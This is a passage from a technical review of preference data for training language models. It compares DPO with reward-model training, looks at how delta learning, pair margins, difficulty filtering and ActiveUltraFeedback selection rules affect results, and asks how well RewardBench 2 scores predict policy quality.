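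The policy got worse when trained on the two datasets that preferred the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. During training, both the preferred and rejected responses became less likely, as in likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both responses are much better than anything the policy writes, making both less likely suppresses good behaviour.

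It is less clear what the gap between chosen and rejected solutions consists of. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tests whether it is mainly the correctness of the final answer. The experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths solutions from a smaller model, with every combination of right and wrong answers in the chosen and rejected positions. The starting score was about 71.1%, and all four versions ended between 71.9% and 73.0%. Even training the model to prefer wrong answers to right ones raised its score slightly, so something else in the solutions, or in the training itself, must account for part of the gain.

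### Habits of a fixed pair of models

The proof for the simple classifier requires that the teachers' errors not overwhelm the useful difference. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a single pair of models makes this likely, because each model has habits that persist across the whole dataset. If the larger model uses bullet points in a share p of its responses and the smaller one in a share q, a classifier that looks only at bullet points identifies the chosen response with accuracy

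1/2 + |p − q| / 2

With shares of 80% and 30%, that is 75%. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce it. Balancing the models' average use of bullet points doesn't prevent shortcuts either, because one model may use more than the other for maths and fewer for code, and a policy can learn a separate shortcut for each.

Curci and colleagues took the prompts from a DPO dataset made for OLMo 2, an open model family, and generated new responses with one pair of models at a time. The original dataset contained responses from many models, ranked by a language-model judge. Training on it raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 policy's average score across four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while training on the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points. Policies from other families showed a similar pattern.

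The policies easily fit the single-pair data. During training they ranked about 27% more of those pairs correctly than of the original ones, but this didn't raise their benchmark scores. Length was an easy clue in some datasets. Qwen3-4B wrote the longer response 82% of the time when paired with a much smaller model from the same family. Policies trained on two OLMo 2 pairings still did badly, even though the responses showed almost no length difference. For one of those pairings, a classifier given only formatting features scored 83% at telling chosen from rejected maths answers, where guessing scores 50%. For another pair of models it scored 100%.

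The original dataset differed in its judge as well as its variety, so Curci and colleagues also built a dataset from nine models without a judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark scores and labeled the response from the higher tier as preferred. The mean gain rose from 0.55 points with the average single pair to 1.45 with this dataset for one policy, from 0.82 to 2.00 for another, and from 0.15 to 0.54 for a third. A fourth did not benefit. All gained much less than they did from the judged data, so diversity can explain only part of the difference.

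This is the same shortcut problem that affects evaluators, and it weakens the idea that diversity matters mainly for evaluators. It doesn't overturn the results of Geng and colleagues, since Curci and colleagues didn't test that study's 8-billion-parameter policy or its best pair of Qwen 2.5 models. But it does make model size a risky substitute for a label. A developer can check for the problem with little compute by training a classifier on length and formatting before running DPO.

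### How good the chosen response has to be

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reaches a conclusion that seems opposed to delta learning: the quality of the chosen responses matters most. Its theory starts with the policy that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions:

π(response) ∝ π_ref(response) × (π_chosen(response) / π_rejected(response))^(1/β)

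The policy learns to assign more probability to a response that is more common among the chosen than among the rejected. If good responses never appear in the data, the argument goes, nothing in the loss raises their probability.

The formula itself, however, predicts delta learning. Suppose the number of headings follows a bell curve with a mean of 3 in chosen responses, 2 in rejected ones and 5.9 in the reference policy's, each with a standard deviation of 1. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy has a mean of 15.9. It overshoots the chosen responses because the ratio of chosen to rejected probability keeps rising beyond the range of the data. Real data provide almost no evidence about responses that far out, so the policy's behaviour there depends on how the network generalises. The policy may extend a habit such as adding headings or checking each step, but it is unlikely to learn a fact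 that appears in neither response.

The experiments used the same starting policy as Geng and colleagues, with a reward model to score quality. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judge compares a policy's answers with a baseline's. Its *length-controlled win rate* corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Change to the DPO data | Gain in length-controlled win rate |
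|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, similar gap | 7.1 to 8.7 points |
| Wider gap, same chosen responses | 0.8 to 1.4 points |

In the second row, the average gap grew from 1.9 to 3.5 in one comparison and from 1.3 to 4.5 in the other. Even tripling the gap did little, which agrees with the plateau that Geng and colleagues found. Very poor chosen responses were less useful in both studies. When Geng and colleagues took them from a 1.5-billion-parameter model much weaker than the policy, the policy's average rose by only 2.1 points. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, training the policy to prefer low-quality responses to the worst ones in one dataset cut its instruction-following score from 74.3 to 66.5, although its win rate rose.

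The two studies differ on whether it helps to use chosen responses that are better than the policy's own. Geng and colleagues found little benefit on average across 11 benchmarks. The large gains in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* are on AlpacaEval 2, and the same comparisons changed scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, by only 1.4 to 3.0 points. Better chosen responses may mostly improve the qualities that affect a judge's scores for open-ended answers.

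### Experiments that vary the margin

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied the external margin more finely. For each prompt, they sampled 200 responses from the policy and scored them with a reward model. They kept seven: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven responses make 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained four models on each, producing 84 policies.

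The best pair usually had a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected response two standard deviations below it. Trained on such pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points more than with the usual method of choosing the highest-scoring response and rejecting the lowest. When the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was only 34.63%. No dataset made a policy worse than it was before training.

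Changing only the rejected response caused that drop of over 13 points, which seems to contradict the small effect of the gap in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. However, Xiao and colleagues took both responses from the policy itself, so pairs with close scores were probably also similar in content. Their smallest gaps may also be below the level where the benefit flattens out.

The widest gap produced the lowest training loss but weaker policies, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting. The exact position of the rejected response may not matter much. For practical use, they recommend the lowest-scoring of five random samples as a substitute for a response two standard deviations below the mean, but if scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below.

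In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how hard each preference pair is for a policy to learn. They split a dataset in half, trained a policy on one half with DPO and recorded its loss on each pair in the other half, then averaged the losses over repeated splits. A high loss means a policy trained on similar data gives the preferred response an implicit reward only slightly higher than the rejected one's, or lower. Different models and runs learned the pairs in much the same order, so difficulty isn't just an accident of one run.

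Dropping the hardest pairs helped all four models tested, on two datasets. Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of machine-labelled comparisons, raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9 to 16% over ordinary DPO. Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

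*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* instead recommends using an existing DPO-trained model to compute each pair's implicit reward gap, then keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. On four datasets, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on these pairs had length-controlled win rates 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than one trained on a random 10%. It also matched or beat a policy trained on the full dataset, except on UltraFeedback, where it scored 0.03 points lower.

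### Two meanings of difficulty

Part of this disagreement comes from using "difficult" for two things. A pair can be hard because the responses are about equally good, which is a small external margin, or because the policy hasn't yet learned which is better, which is a small or negative implicit margin. The two can combine in four ways:

| | Policy already favours the chosen response | Policy is undecided or favours the rejected response |
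|---|---|---|
| Clear contrast | Little left to learn | A strong and reliable correction |
| Near-tie | Little change | A strong push, in a direction that is largely chance |

Advice to choose clear contrasts is compatible with advice to choose pairs the policy gets wrong, because the best pairs for a policy are both. Xiao and colleagues found that pairs with small external margins make poor training data, which doesn't contradict a method that selects pairs with small implicit margins.

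The distinction also helps to interpret a test by Gao and colleagues. They suspected that their hardest pairs might be mislabelled, so they reversed the labels on the hardest 40%, but performance did not recover. This is evidence against widespread labelling errors, but it can't rule out near-ties, because their labels are close to random and remain so when reversed. Gao and colleagues instead attribute the harm to the model's limited capacity, and this explanation is supported by the fact that larger models tolerate hard pairs better.

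Near-ties and doubtful labels are common. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five open DPO datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the reward model scored the chosen response higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs, and Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some of the disputed pairs contain nearly identical responses. They also found that filtering by reward alone, or by prompt quality alone, was not enough to produce a good dataset.

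Separating the margins does not reconcile Gao and colleagues with the study that keeps the smallest gaps, because both use implicit scores and both include UltraFeedback. That study ranks gaps by signed value, so the pairs its scoring model gets backwards come first. Gao and colleagues discard pairs of that kind.

Neither study measures the implicit margin of the policy it trains, which is zero for every pair at the start. Gao and colleagues use models closely related to that policy. The other study uses a different model that has already had DPO training elsewhere, so its gap is, strictly speaking, an external margin. This weakens its theoretical argument that pairs with small gaps receive large gradients, because a pair that is hard for the scoring model need not have a large weight in the new policy's training. It also makes the result harder to reconcile with the experiments of Xiao and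 colleagues, in which small external margins failed.

The amount of data may explain some of the remaining conflict. Training on a random 10% of one of the four datasets gave a win rate of 19.60%, compared with 18.13% for the full set, so using fewer pairs was itself an advantage there. Removing hard pairs has a larger effect than selecting them, and Gao and colleagues found that effect in four models, whereas the opposing result comes from one policy. On present evidence, a developer using DPO has better reason to drop the hardest pairs than to seek them out. A more decisive experiment would score the same pairs for both margins and train a policy on each of the four groups in the table.

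### When diverse or random data are enough

The best data also depend on how far along the policy is in training. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) compared fixed datasets with responses the policy generated during training (on-policy data) in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*. On-policy data were three times as effective as fixed data for Llama 3, but 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr, another open model.

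To explain the difference, they propose an *alignment stage assumption*. In an initial *preference injection* stage, the policy doesn't yet reflect the preferences, and it benefits from diverse responses, which its own samples may not provide. In a later *preference fine-tuning* stage, it benefits more from high-quality responses. They also propose an algorithm to locate the boundary between the stages and test it on five models and two training methods. On this account, a policy needs diverse responses too, at least early in training.

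*What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that drawing 10% of the rejected responses from the policy helped more when the chosen responses were good. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good chosen responses and from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones.

Once a policy generates its own candidates, carefully selecting which ones to label may add little. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random choice with an active method in online DPO, where the policy keeps producing new responses and a judge labels them. The active method picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the response pairs with the largest implicit margins in either direction. A label on such a pair either confirms the policy's existing preference and changes little, or contradicts it and produces a large correction.

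Across four models of up to 7 billion parameters, the active method had no consistent advantage in win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that the policy's own samples are already varied and relevant enough for it to learn well from random pairs. They tested only one active method, so a rule based on external margins or diversity might do better.

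The choice of judge mattered more. With a weak reward model as judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons with the model they started from while losing over 10 points of accuracy on standard benchmarks. Active selection did help prevent such collapses in the most fragile case, Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness with a safety reward model as judge. Random selection lowered its benchmark accuracy by 9.55 points on average, with very large differences between runs, while active selection left it almost unchanged.

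## The same pairs used to train a reward model and a policy

Most of the experiments so far trained only an evaluator or only a policy. They also used different prompts, base models and labellers, so comparing them can't show whether the two models need different pairs. ActiveUltraFeedback, Melikidze and colleagues' system for collecting preference data, allows a more direct test. The team made nine datasets from the same prompts, added an existing one, and trained both a reward model and a DPO policy on each, always starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

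### How ActiveUltraFeedback chooses pairs

The roughly 60,000 prompts come from UltraFeedback. For each prompt, 30 open models with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters each write a response. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses, a judge decides which is better, and that one labelled pair goes into the dataset. The judge is a large Qwen 3 model that rates each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average is labelled the better one.

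Five of the rules need a running estimate of how good each response is. The estimate comes from 20 small networks that share the features of an existing reward model. The average of their predictions is the estimated score, and the standard deviation measures its uncertainty. After every 64 prompts, the team retrains the networks on the pairs labelled so far.

Suppose the estimated scores of the four news summaries, A to D, equal their true qualities of 2.0, 1.8, 0.5 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2. The networks' scores vary most for C, the summary that misses the main point. The ranges within one standard deviation are 1.7 to 2.3 for A, 1.6 to 2.0 for B, −0.4 to 1.4 for C, and −0.2 to 0.2 for D.

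The DeltaUCB rule picks the pair with the largest gap that these ranges allow. A could beat C by 2.3 − (−0.4) = 2.7 and D by only 2.5, so the rule picks A and C, although D has the lower estimated score. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is least certain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that C beats D could be anywhere from 35% to 83%, the widest range of any pair, while for A against D it runs only from 82% to 92%. The other rules work as follows:

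| Rule | How it picks a pair | Pair picked here | Responses the judge must rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | Any of the six | 2 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random responses, with one of the other three | A with B, C or D | 4 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all responses, according to the judge | A and D | All |
| InfoMax | Widest range of possible win rates | C and D | 2 |
| DTS | Top responses from two random draws within the ranges | A and B | 2 |
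| MaxMinLCB | The response with the best worst case, and its most dangerous rival | A and B | 2 |
| DRTS | Top of one random draw, bottom of another | A and D, 63% of the time | 2 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest possible gap | A and C | 2 |

DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on finding the best option through pairwise comparisons, so they tend to pair strong candidates with each other. Melikidze and colleagues designed DRTS and DeltaUCB to find clearly contrasting pairs without rating every response.

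The ninth dataset, DeltaQwen, follows the delta learning recipe. It always labels the response from Qwen 3's 32-billion-parameter model as preferred over the one from the 0.6-billion-parameter model, so no judge has to choose between them.

### What each dataset produced

The policy gains below are averages over four benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and tests of maths, instruction following and truthfulness. The reward-model gains are on RewardBench 2. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1. Before training, the policy scored 0.506 and the reward model 0.290. The quality gap is the difference between the judge's average ratings of chosen and rejected responses.

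| Dataset | Quality gap | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | 1.6 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DRTS | 2.8 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.6 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | 3.3 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Random | 1.0 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | – | +0.037 | +0.295 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 0.9 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| DTS | 0.3 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| InfoMax | 0.5 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
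| MaxMinLCB | 0.2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |

DeltaQwen produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model. InfoMax tied for the worst policy, yet its reward model was as good as the one trained on random pairs (the team treats differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as noise). These two results are the best evidence that the same pairs can suit a policy but not a reward model, or the reverse.

In most of the remaining rows, the same data helped or hurt both models. DTS and MaxMinLCB, which often pair two strong answers, did worse than random selection for both the policy and the reward model. The three rules that select pairs with a clear contrast did better than random for both. Without DeltaQwen, the correlation between policy gain and reward-model gain is about 0.75. Over all ten datasets it is about −0.08, which on its own would suggest that the two gains are unrelated.

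Melikidze and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other sets of prompts. The correlation was between −0.14 and 0.00 with DeltaQwen included and between 0.42 and 0.76 without it.

The correlation rests on only nine or ten points, some of them uncertain. When the team reran DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, the reward-model gains averaged +0.277 and +0.282, about the same as the single run with random pairs. Using these averages lowers the correlation without DeltaQwen from 0.75 to 0.47. The policy gains held up better, at +0.114 and +0.101, more than twice the gain from random pairs. Clear contrasts therefore help DPO policies a great deal, but for reward models it is safer to conclude only that they do no harm.

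For the five rules that use estimated scores, the team also tuned the settings separately for policies and reward models, so the two gains in each of those rows may come from slightly different pairs. This doesn't affect DeltaQwen, which has nothing to tune, or InfoMax, for which the same settings were best for both.

The policies also needed less data than the reward models. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave a better policy than 60,000 random ones. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the original dataset.

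### Clear contrasts or narrow sources

DeltaQwen's pairs have a clear contrast and come from a narrow source, and either could explain its poor reward model. The contrast is the less likely cause, because DRTS, DeltaUCB and MaxMin all have larger average quality gaps, and MaxMin, whose gap is twice DeltaQwen's, produced one of the best reward models.

Its source is far narrower, since a larger model wrote every chosen response and a smaller one wrote every rejected response. A reward model can therefore learn to separate the pairs by authorship alone, which is of little use on a benchmark with responses from many models. The same shortcut hurts a DPO policy less, because a policy that writes more like the larger model usually writes better. Melikidze and colleagues also blame the lack of diversity. Unchecked labels may have contributed, since the smaller model's response is sometimes better.

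A better test would vary the gap and the sources separately. The team came close when they ran DRTS with smaller pools of response models:

| Response models | Policy gain |
|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 |

A policy evidently needs a range of quality more than a large number of sources. But the team trained no reward models on these pools, so it is unknown whether ten models would also be enough for an evaluator.

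DeltaQwen's success in training policies depends on DPO. Melikidze and colleagues also trained policies with IPO and SimPO, two related methods that learn directly from pairs but use different losses. With these methods, DeltaQwen did worse than random pairs (+0.098 against +0.123 with IPO, and +0.145 against +0.166 with SimPO), while DRTS did better than random pairs with both. So DeltaQwen, the dataset that best illustrates the conflict, is a poor choice for training a reward model and for two of the three kinds of policy training.

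InfoMax often picks responses from small, older models, whose quality is erratic and therefore uncertain. The preferred responses in its pairs averaged only 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for random pairs and 4.9 for DTS. This hurts a policy, which learns to write more like the preferred responses, but a reward model can learn as much from ranking two mediocre answers as from ranking two good ones. Training with IPO on the InfoMax pairs reduced the policy's score on the maths benchmark from 0.758 to almost zero.

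This points to a narrower conflict than the one between near-ties and clear contrasts. A reward model can learn from pairs in which both responses are weak, and it has to rank weak responses correctly if a policy might produce them. A policy usually has to be trained on pairs in which the chosen response is good. Delta learning shows exceptions, but these depend on the two responses differing in a useful direction, and selecting pairs for uncertainty doesn't select for that.

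Results on Skywork's public preference dataset, which is older than the one described above and was curated for reward models, also suggest that the difference is real. The dataset's original pairs improved the reward model by 0.377, more than any selection rule applied to the same prompts, but improved the policy by only 0.044. MaxMin pairs improved the policy by 0.108 and the reward model by 0.325. If a developer had used the MaxMin pairs for both models, the reward model would have scored about 0.05 lower on its benchmark than with the original pairs.

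### Two studies that favour easy pairs for both

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to separate difficulty from other differences between datasets. They assumed access to an oracle, a reward model that gives the true quality of every response, and called a pair easy if the oracle's scores for its two responses were far apart. They trained reward models, DPO policies and policies trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Easier pairs worked better in all three cases, especially with small base models. Training on the easiest 20% of the data often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute.

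On this evidence, evaluators and policies don't need different margins. But an oracle removes several of the problems that make near-ties attractive for evaluators. It gives quality a single score that everyone agrees on, whereas in practice a close pair may be informative because people have to weigh accuracy against brevity. It also finds easy pairs without error, but developers train reward models because they lack such a scorer.

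Wibisono and colleagues found that the advantage of easy pairs persists when reward estimates are noisy. But real scorers also make systematic errors, such as overrating long responses, and an evaluator trained on the pairs they rate as easy may learn the same bias.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, had no oracle. They trained a first reward model on HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and used it to measure the gap in every pair. They kept the pairs with the largest gaps, trained a new reward model on those and used it to train a policy with PPO. They also tried the same filter on DPO data, with gaps from a DPO-trained model. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers with the preferred responses in the test set. The win rates below are the best that each method reached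 over several dataset sizes:

| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, PPO | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, PPO | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B, PPO | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

Part of the gain probably comes from removing bad labels. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. It agreed with 83% of the original labels in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, but with fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest. Reward models trained on the pairs with the smallest gaps instead of the largest were right less than half the time.

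They also give a theoretical reason to prefer large gaps. Let p be the true chance that a labeller prefers the chosen response. An ideal loss would give the label a weight of p and the opposite label a weight of 1 − p, but most datasets have one label per pair, and the usual loss gives it full weight. For a single pair, the difference between the two losses is

mismatch = (1 − p) × gap in the reward model's scores

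Lin and colleagues average the two squared factors separately and conclude that the mismatch is smallest when p is high and similar across pairs. But both factors depend on the gap. If the reward model's probabilities are right, the mismatch is 0.09 for a gap of 0.2, rises to 0.28 for a gap of 1.3 and falls to 0.07 for a gap of 4. The argument therefore supports choosing very clear contrasts over moderate ones, but only the experiments support dropping near-ties.

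Filtering out too many pairs can also lower win rates. Lin and colleagues got the highest win rates when they kept roughly half the pairs, much more than the 20% that was often enough with an oracle. They suspect that a smaller set gives the reward model too simple a picture of what people want. A pair is easy for a learned scorer partly because it resembles pairs the scorer already handles well, so a strict filter may also remove variety.

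### What benchmark accuracy misses

The filtered reward models in Lin and colleagues' study were hardly more accurate on held-out pairs than the unfiltered ones, but they produced clearly better policies. Their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that a reward model gave to the labelled choice, did improve. That figure can rise just because the scores are more spread out. If a reward model is right more often than wrong, doubling all its scores can raise the figure without changing any rankings. A wider spread also gives the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty, which could account for some of the policies' gains.

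ActiveUltraFeedback has the opposite limitation, because it scored its reward models only on RewardBench 2 and never used them to train a policy. A gain of +0.339 therefore shows that a reward model ranks a fixed set of responses well, but not how well the model would resist over-optimisation.

When Melikidze and colleagues were choosing a model to label their pairs, one of the Skywork-V2 reward models scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, while the judge they eventually used scored 0.744. But in early experiments, policies trained on the Skywork model's labels were significantly worse. Benchmark accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to which evaluator gives better training labels, and so to which dataset produces the better evaluator.

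### Why the same pairs can produce a better evaluator than policy

So far the question has been which pairs suit each model. Another question is whether a fixed set of pairs is better used to train a policy directly or to train a reward model that is then used to train the policy.

The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, seems to favour training the policy directly on the labelled pairs. Processing data can lose information but cannot add any. A reward model is computed from the pairs, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do. The scores it gives to the policy's new responses also derive from those pairs.

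*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves this objection under two assumptions. Every policy also defines a score for each response, which is the response's log-probability. If reward models can represent exactly the scores that policies define, and training always finds the best fit, then training a policy directly on the pairs produces the same policy as training a reward model on them and then optimizing a policy against it.

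In practice they don't. The paper's experiments use small Pythia models that summarise online posts, with human comparisons as data. The reward model and the DPO policy start from the same checkpoint and see the same pairs. For the two-stage route, the policy writes 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the policy to prefer the top one to the bottom one. This keeps the loss the same and changes only the data. GPT-4o compared the results with summaries written by people:

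| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human summaries only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the labelled pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Reward model, then DPO on its rankings | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on the labelled pairs, then on the reward model's rankings | 59.3% | 59.4% |

A second pass over the labelled pairs raised the smaller model only to 52.2%, so extra training does not explain the difference.

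The paper's favoured explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model takes the finished text and produces one number, whereas a policy writes one word at a time, and the right probability for the first word depends on how good all the possible continuations are. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the same pairs may be enough to learn to judge summaries but not to write them. The reward model discards no information that the policy could easily have used, and it narrows the search to policies that do well by some simple standard.

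Several results fit this account. For picking the best of up to 25 summaries, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model was about as useful to a 6.9-billion-parameter policy as a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. The paper also compared reward models with the implicit scores of DPO policies trained on the same pairs. On held-out comparisons, the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model reached a likelihood of 0.593, and the DPO policy of the same size reached 0.526. A version of DPO without the reference copy reached 0.567, so the reference copy accounts for only part of the difference.

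The account also predicts that the advantage will disappear when judging is no easier than writing. In one test with two-word summaries, adding the reward model raised the win rate from 21.9% to just 23.2%. In another, a summary's quality was its word overlap with a hidden reference summary. A judge would then need to know the reference, and a model that knew it could write it out. The reward model brought no improvement in that test.

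A competing explanation is that reward models make better use of diverse data. The paper tested this by replacing the original pairs, which came from many policies, with pairs written by a single policy and labelled by GPT-4o. If diversity were the explanation, the advantage should have shrunk. Adding the reward model after DPO still raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%, a gain of 8.4 points compared with 9.6 with the original pairs. When the two-stage route started from the imitation model instead, its lead over DPO fell from 6.4 points to 2.0. The paper attributes the drop to the similarity between the new responses and those already labelled. The test counts against a strong version of the diversity argument but does not refute it.

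This helps interpret DeltaQwen. Both datasets are narrow, but in this one the same policy wrote both responses in every pair, so authorship couldn't predict the label. Narrow data seem to harm an evaluator most when a response's source also predicts its label.

### When training the policy directly is better

The advantage of a reward model is not universal. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which route wins when one of the two models is too limited for its job. They first assume unlimited data and perfect training:

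| Which model can represent the ideal? | Result |
|---|---|
| Both | The two routes are equally good |
| Only the reward model | Two stages are at least as good and sometimes better |
| Only the policy | DPO is at least as good and sometimes better |
| Neither, and both have the same limits | The two routes are equally good |

The third row can apply when the reward model is smaller than the policy. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with up to 175 billion. The policy could in principle have learned something from the pairs that the reward model couldn't express.

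For the case of limited data, Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n labelled pairs, the reward model's error is at most on the order of √(k log d / n), while DPO's is at least on the order of d/n. With 5 relevant features out of 10,000 and 10,000 pairs, and ignoring constants, these bounds are about 0.07 for the reward model and 1 for DPO. They differ because only the reward model can exploit the small number of relevant features.

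These bounds separate the two methods only when data are scarce. Since d/n falls faster than the square root, the bounds cross at around 2 million pairs in this example, and beyond that they no longer show that either method is better. The example also shows that a reward model can keep its advantage when responses are short, even though that advantage almost vanished in the experiment with two-word summaries.

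### Extra prompts without labels

A reward model also lets a developer train the policy on prompts for which nobody has compared responses, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. DPO on a fixed dataset can't use such prompts. The new prompts add no information about preferences, so the data-processing inequality still holds, but they give the policy more training in applying what the reward model has learned.

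*Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023) compared DPO with methods that use a reward model in small artificial tasks, where a prompt is a list of numbers and a response is one of a few options. In the larger task, where each method had 50 labelled comparisons, DPO did worst. Using a reward model helped even when the policy was trained only on the labelled prompts, and adding unlabelled prompts helped further. About twice as many unlabelled prompts as labelled ones were enough for most of that further gain. In a simpler task with 20 comparisons, the reward model helped even when the policy used the same well-chosen features as the reward model, so a better representation of the problem can't be the whole reason.

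The benefit was much smaller for real summaries. When *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* nearly tripled the number of prompts used to train the policy, the win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. A pretrained language model probably needs little training to generalise from one post to another, and the extra posts were similar to those already in the data. Unlabelled prompts should help more when the labelled ones leave out whole kinds of request, provided the reward model is still accurate on those requests.

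## How far the evaluator's data should overlap with the policy's

A reward model can guide a policy on prompts that nobody has labelled, but only where its scores are accurate. This is a reason to train it on the prompts the policy will meet and the responses the policy writes. But two models that learn from the same data may also pick up the same mistakes, and an evaluator won't flag a mistake it shares with the policy.

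### Reward models that rank well but train badly

*RewardBench 2* scores a reward model mainly on whether it can pick the one good response out of four. Its team also tested whether a high score predicts a useful reward model. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open policy trained only to imitate demonstrations, using seven benchmarks that covered maths, code, knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's *RewardBench 2* score and the quality of its selections was 0.87. The team chose a weak policy because stronger ones got most of their 16 responses right, which left little to choose between. The correlation may be lower for a strong policy.

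The results were different with reinforcement learning. The team used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO, on prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Three of the reward models were deliberately bad, and the policies trained with them scored between 38.0 and 56.4. The table groups the other 14 reward models by the model each one started from and the preference pairs it was trained on. Skywork is the public preference dataset curated for reward models.

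| Starting model | Training pairs | Reward models | Test score | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Tülu | 6 | 49.8–60.0 | 48.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu 3 | Tülu and Skywork | 3 | 64.8–68.7 | 51.7–53.8 | 59.8–60.4 |
| Tülu 3 | Skywork | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu | 1 | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 2 | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |

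In the first two rows, where the starting model and the data both match the policy's, a rise in the reward model's test score from 49.8 to 68.7 made no visible difference to the result. The highest-scoring reward models produced some of the weakest policies.

The table allows a rough separation of two kinds of mismatch, one in the starting model and one in the training pairs. With the training pairs held fixed, starting the reward model from Llama instead of Tülu lowered the policy's score by 3.7 points on average for the Tülu pairs and 4.9 for the combined set. That is most of the benefit of a well-matched reward model, which adds about 6 points. With the starting model held fixed, replacing the Tülu pairs with Skywork pairs lowered the score by 2.3 points. Each average is based on one to six reward models, but the ranges don't overlap.

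The team attributes the smaller loss to unmatched prompts, but the Skywork pairs also differ from the Tülu pairs in other ways. There are fewer of them (80,000 against 270,000), their labels are different, and only the Tülu collection includes responses from the policy itself. Adding the Skywork pairs to the Tülu pairs did no harm, so the problem seems to be a lack of familiar material rather than the presence of unfamiliar material.

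The larger loss is harder to explain. The Llama-based reward models did best at best-of-16, where they had to rank this same policy's responses, so inaccuracy on its initial responses can't be the cause. Llama 3.1 Instruct is also closely related to Tülu 3, since the two share a base model and differ only in their later training. The reward models may have become inaccurate later, as PPO moved the policy towards new kinds of response. Or they may have ranked the responses correctly but given them scores too similar to guide training.

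### How an accurate reward model can teach slowly

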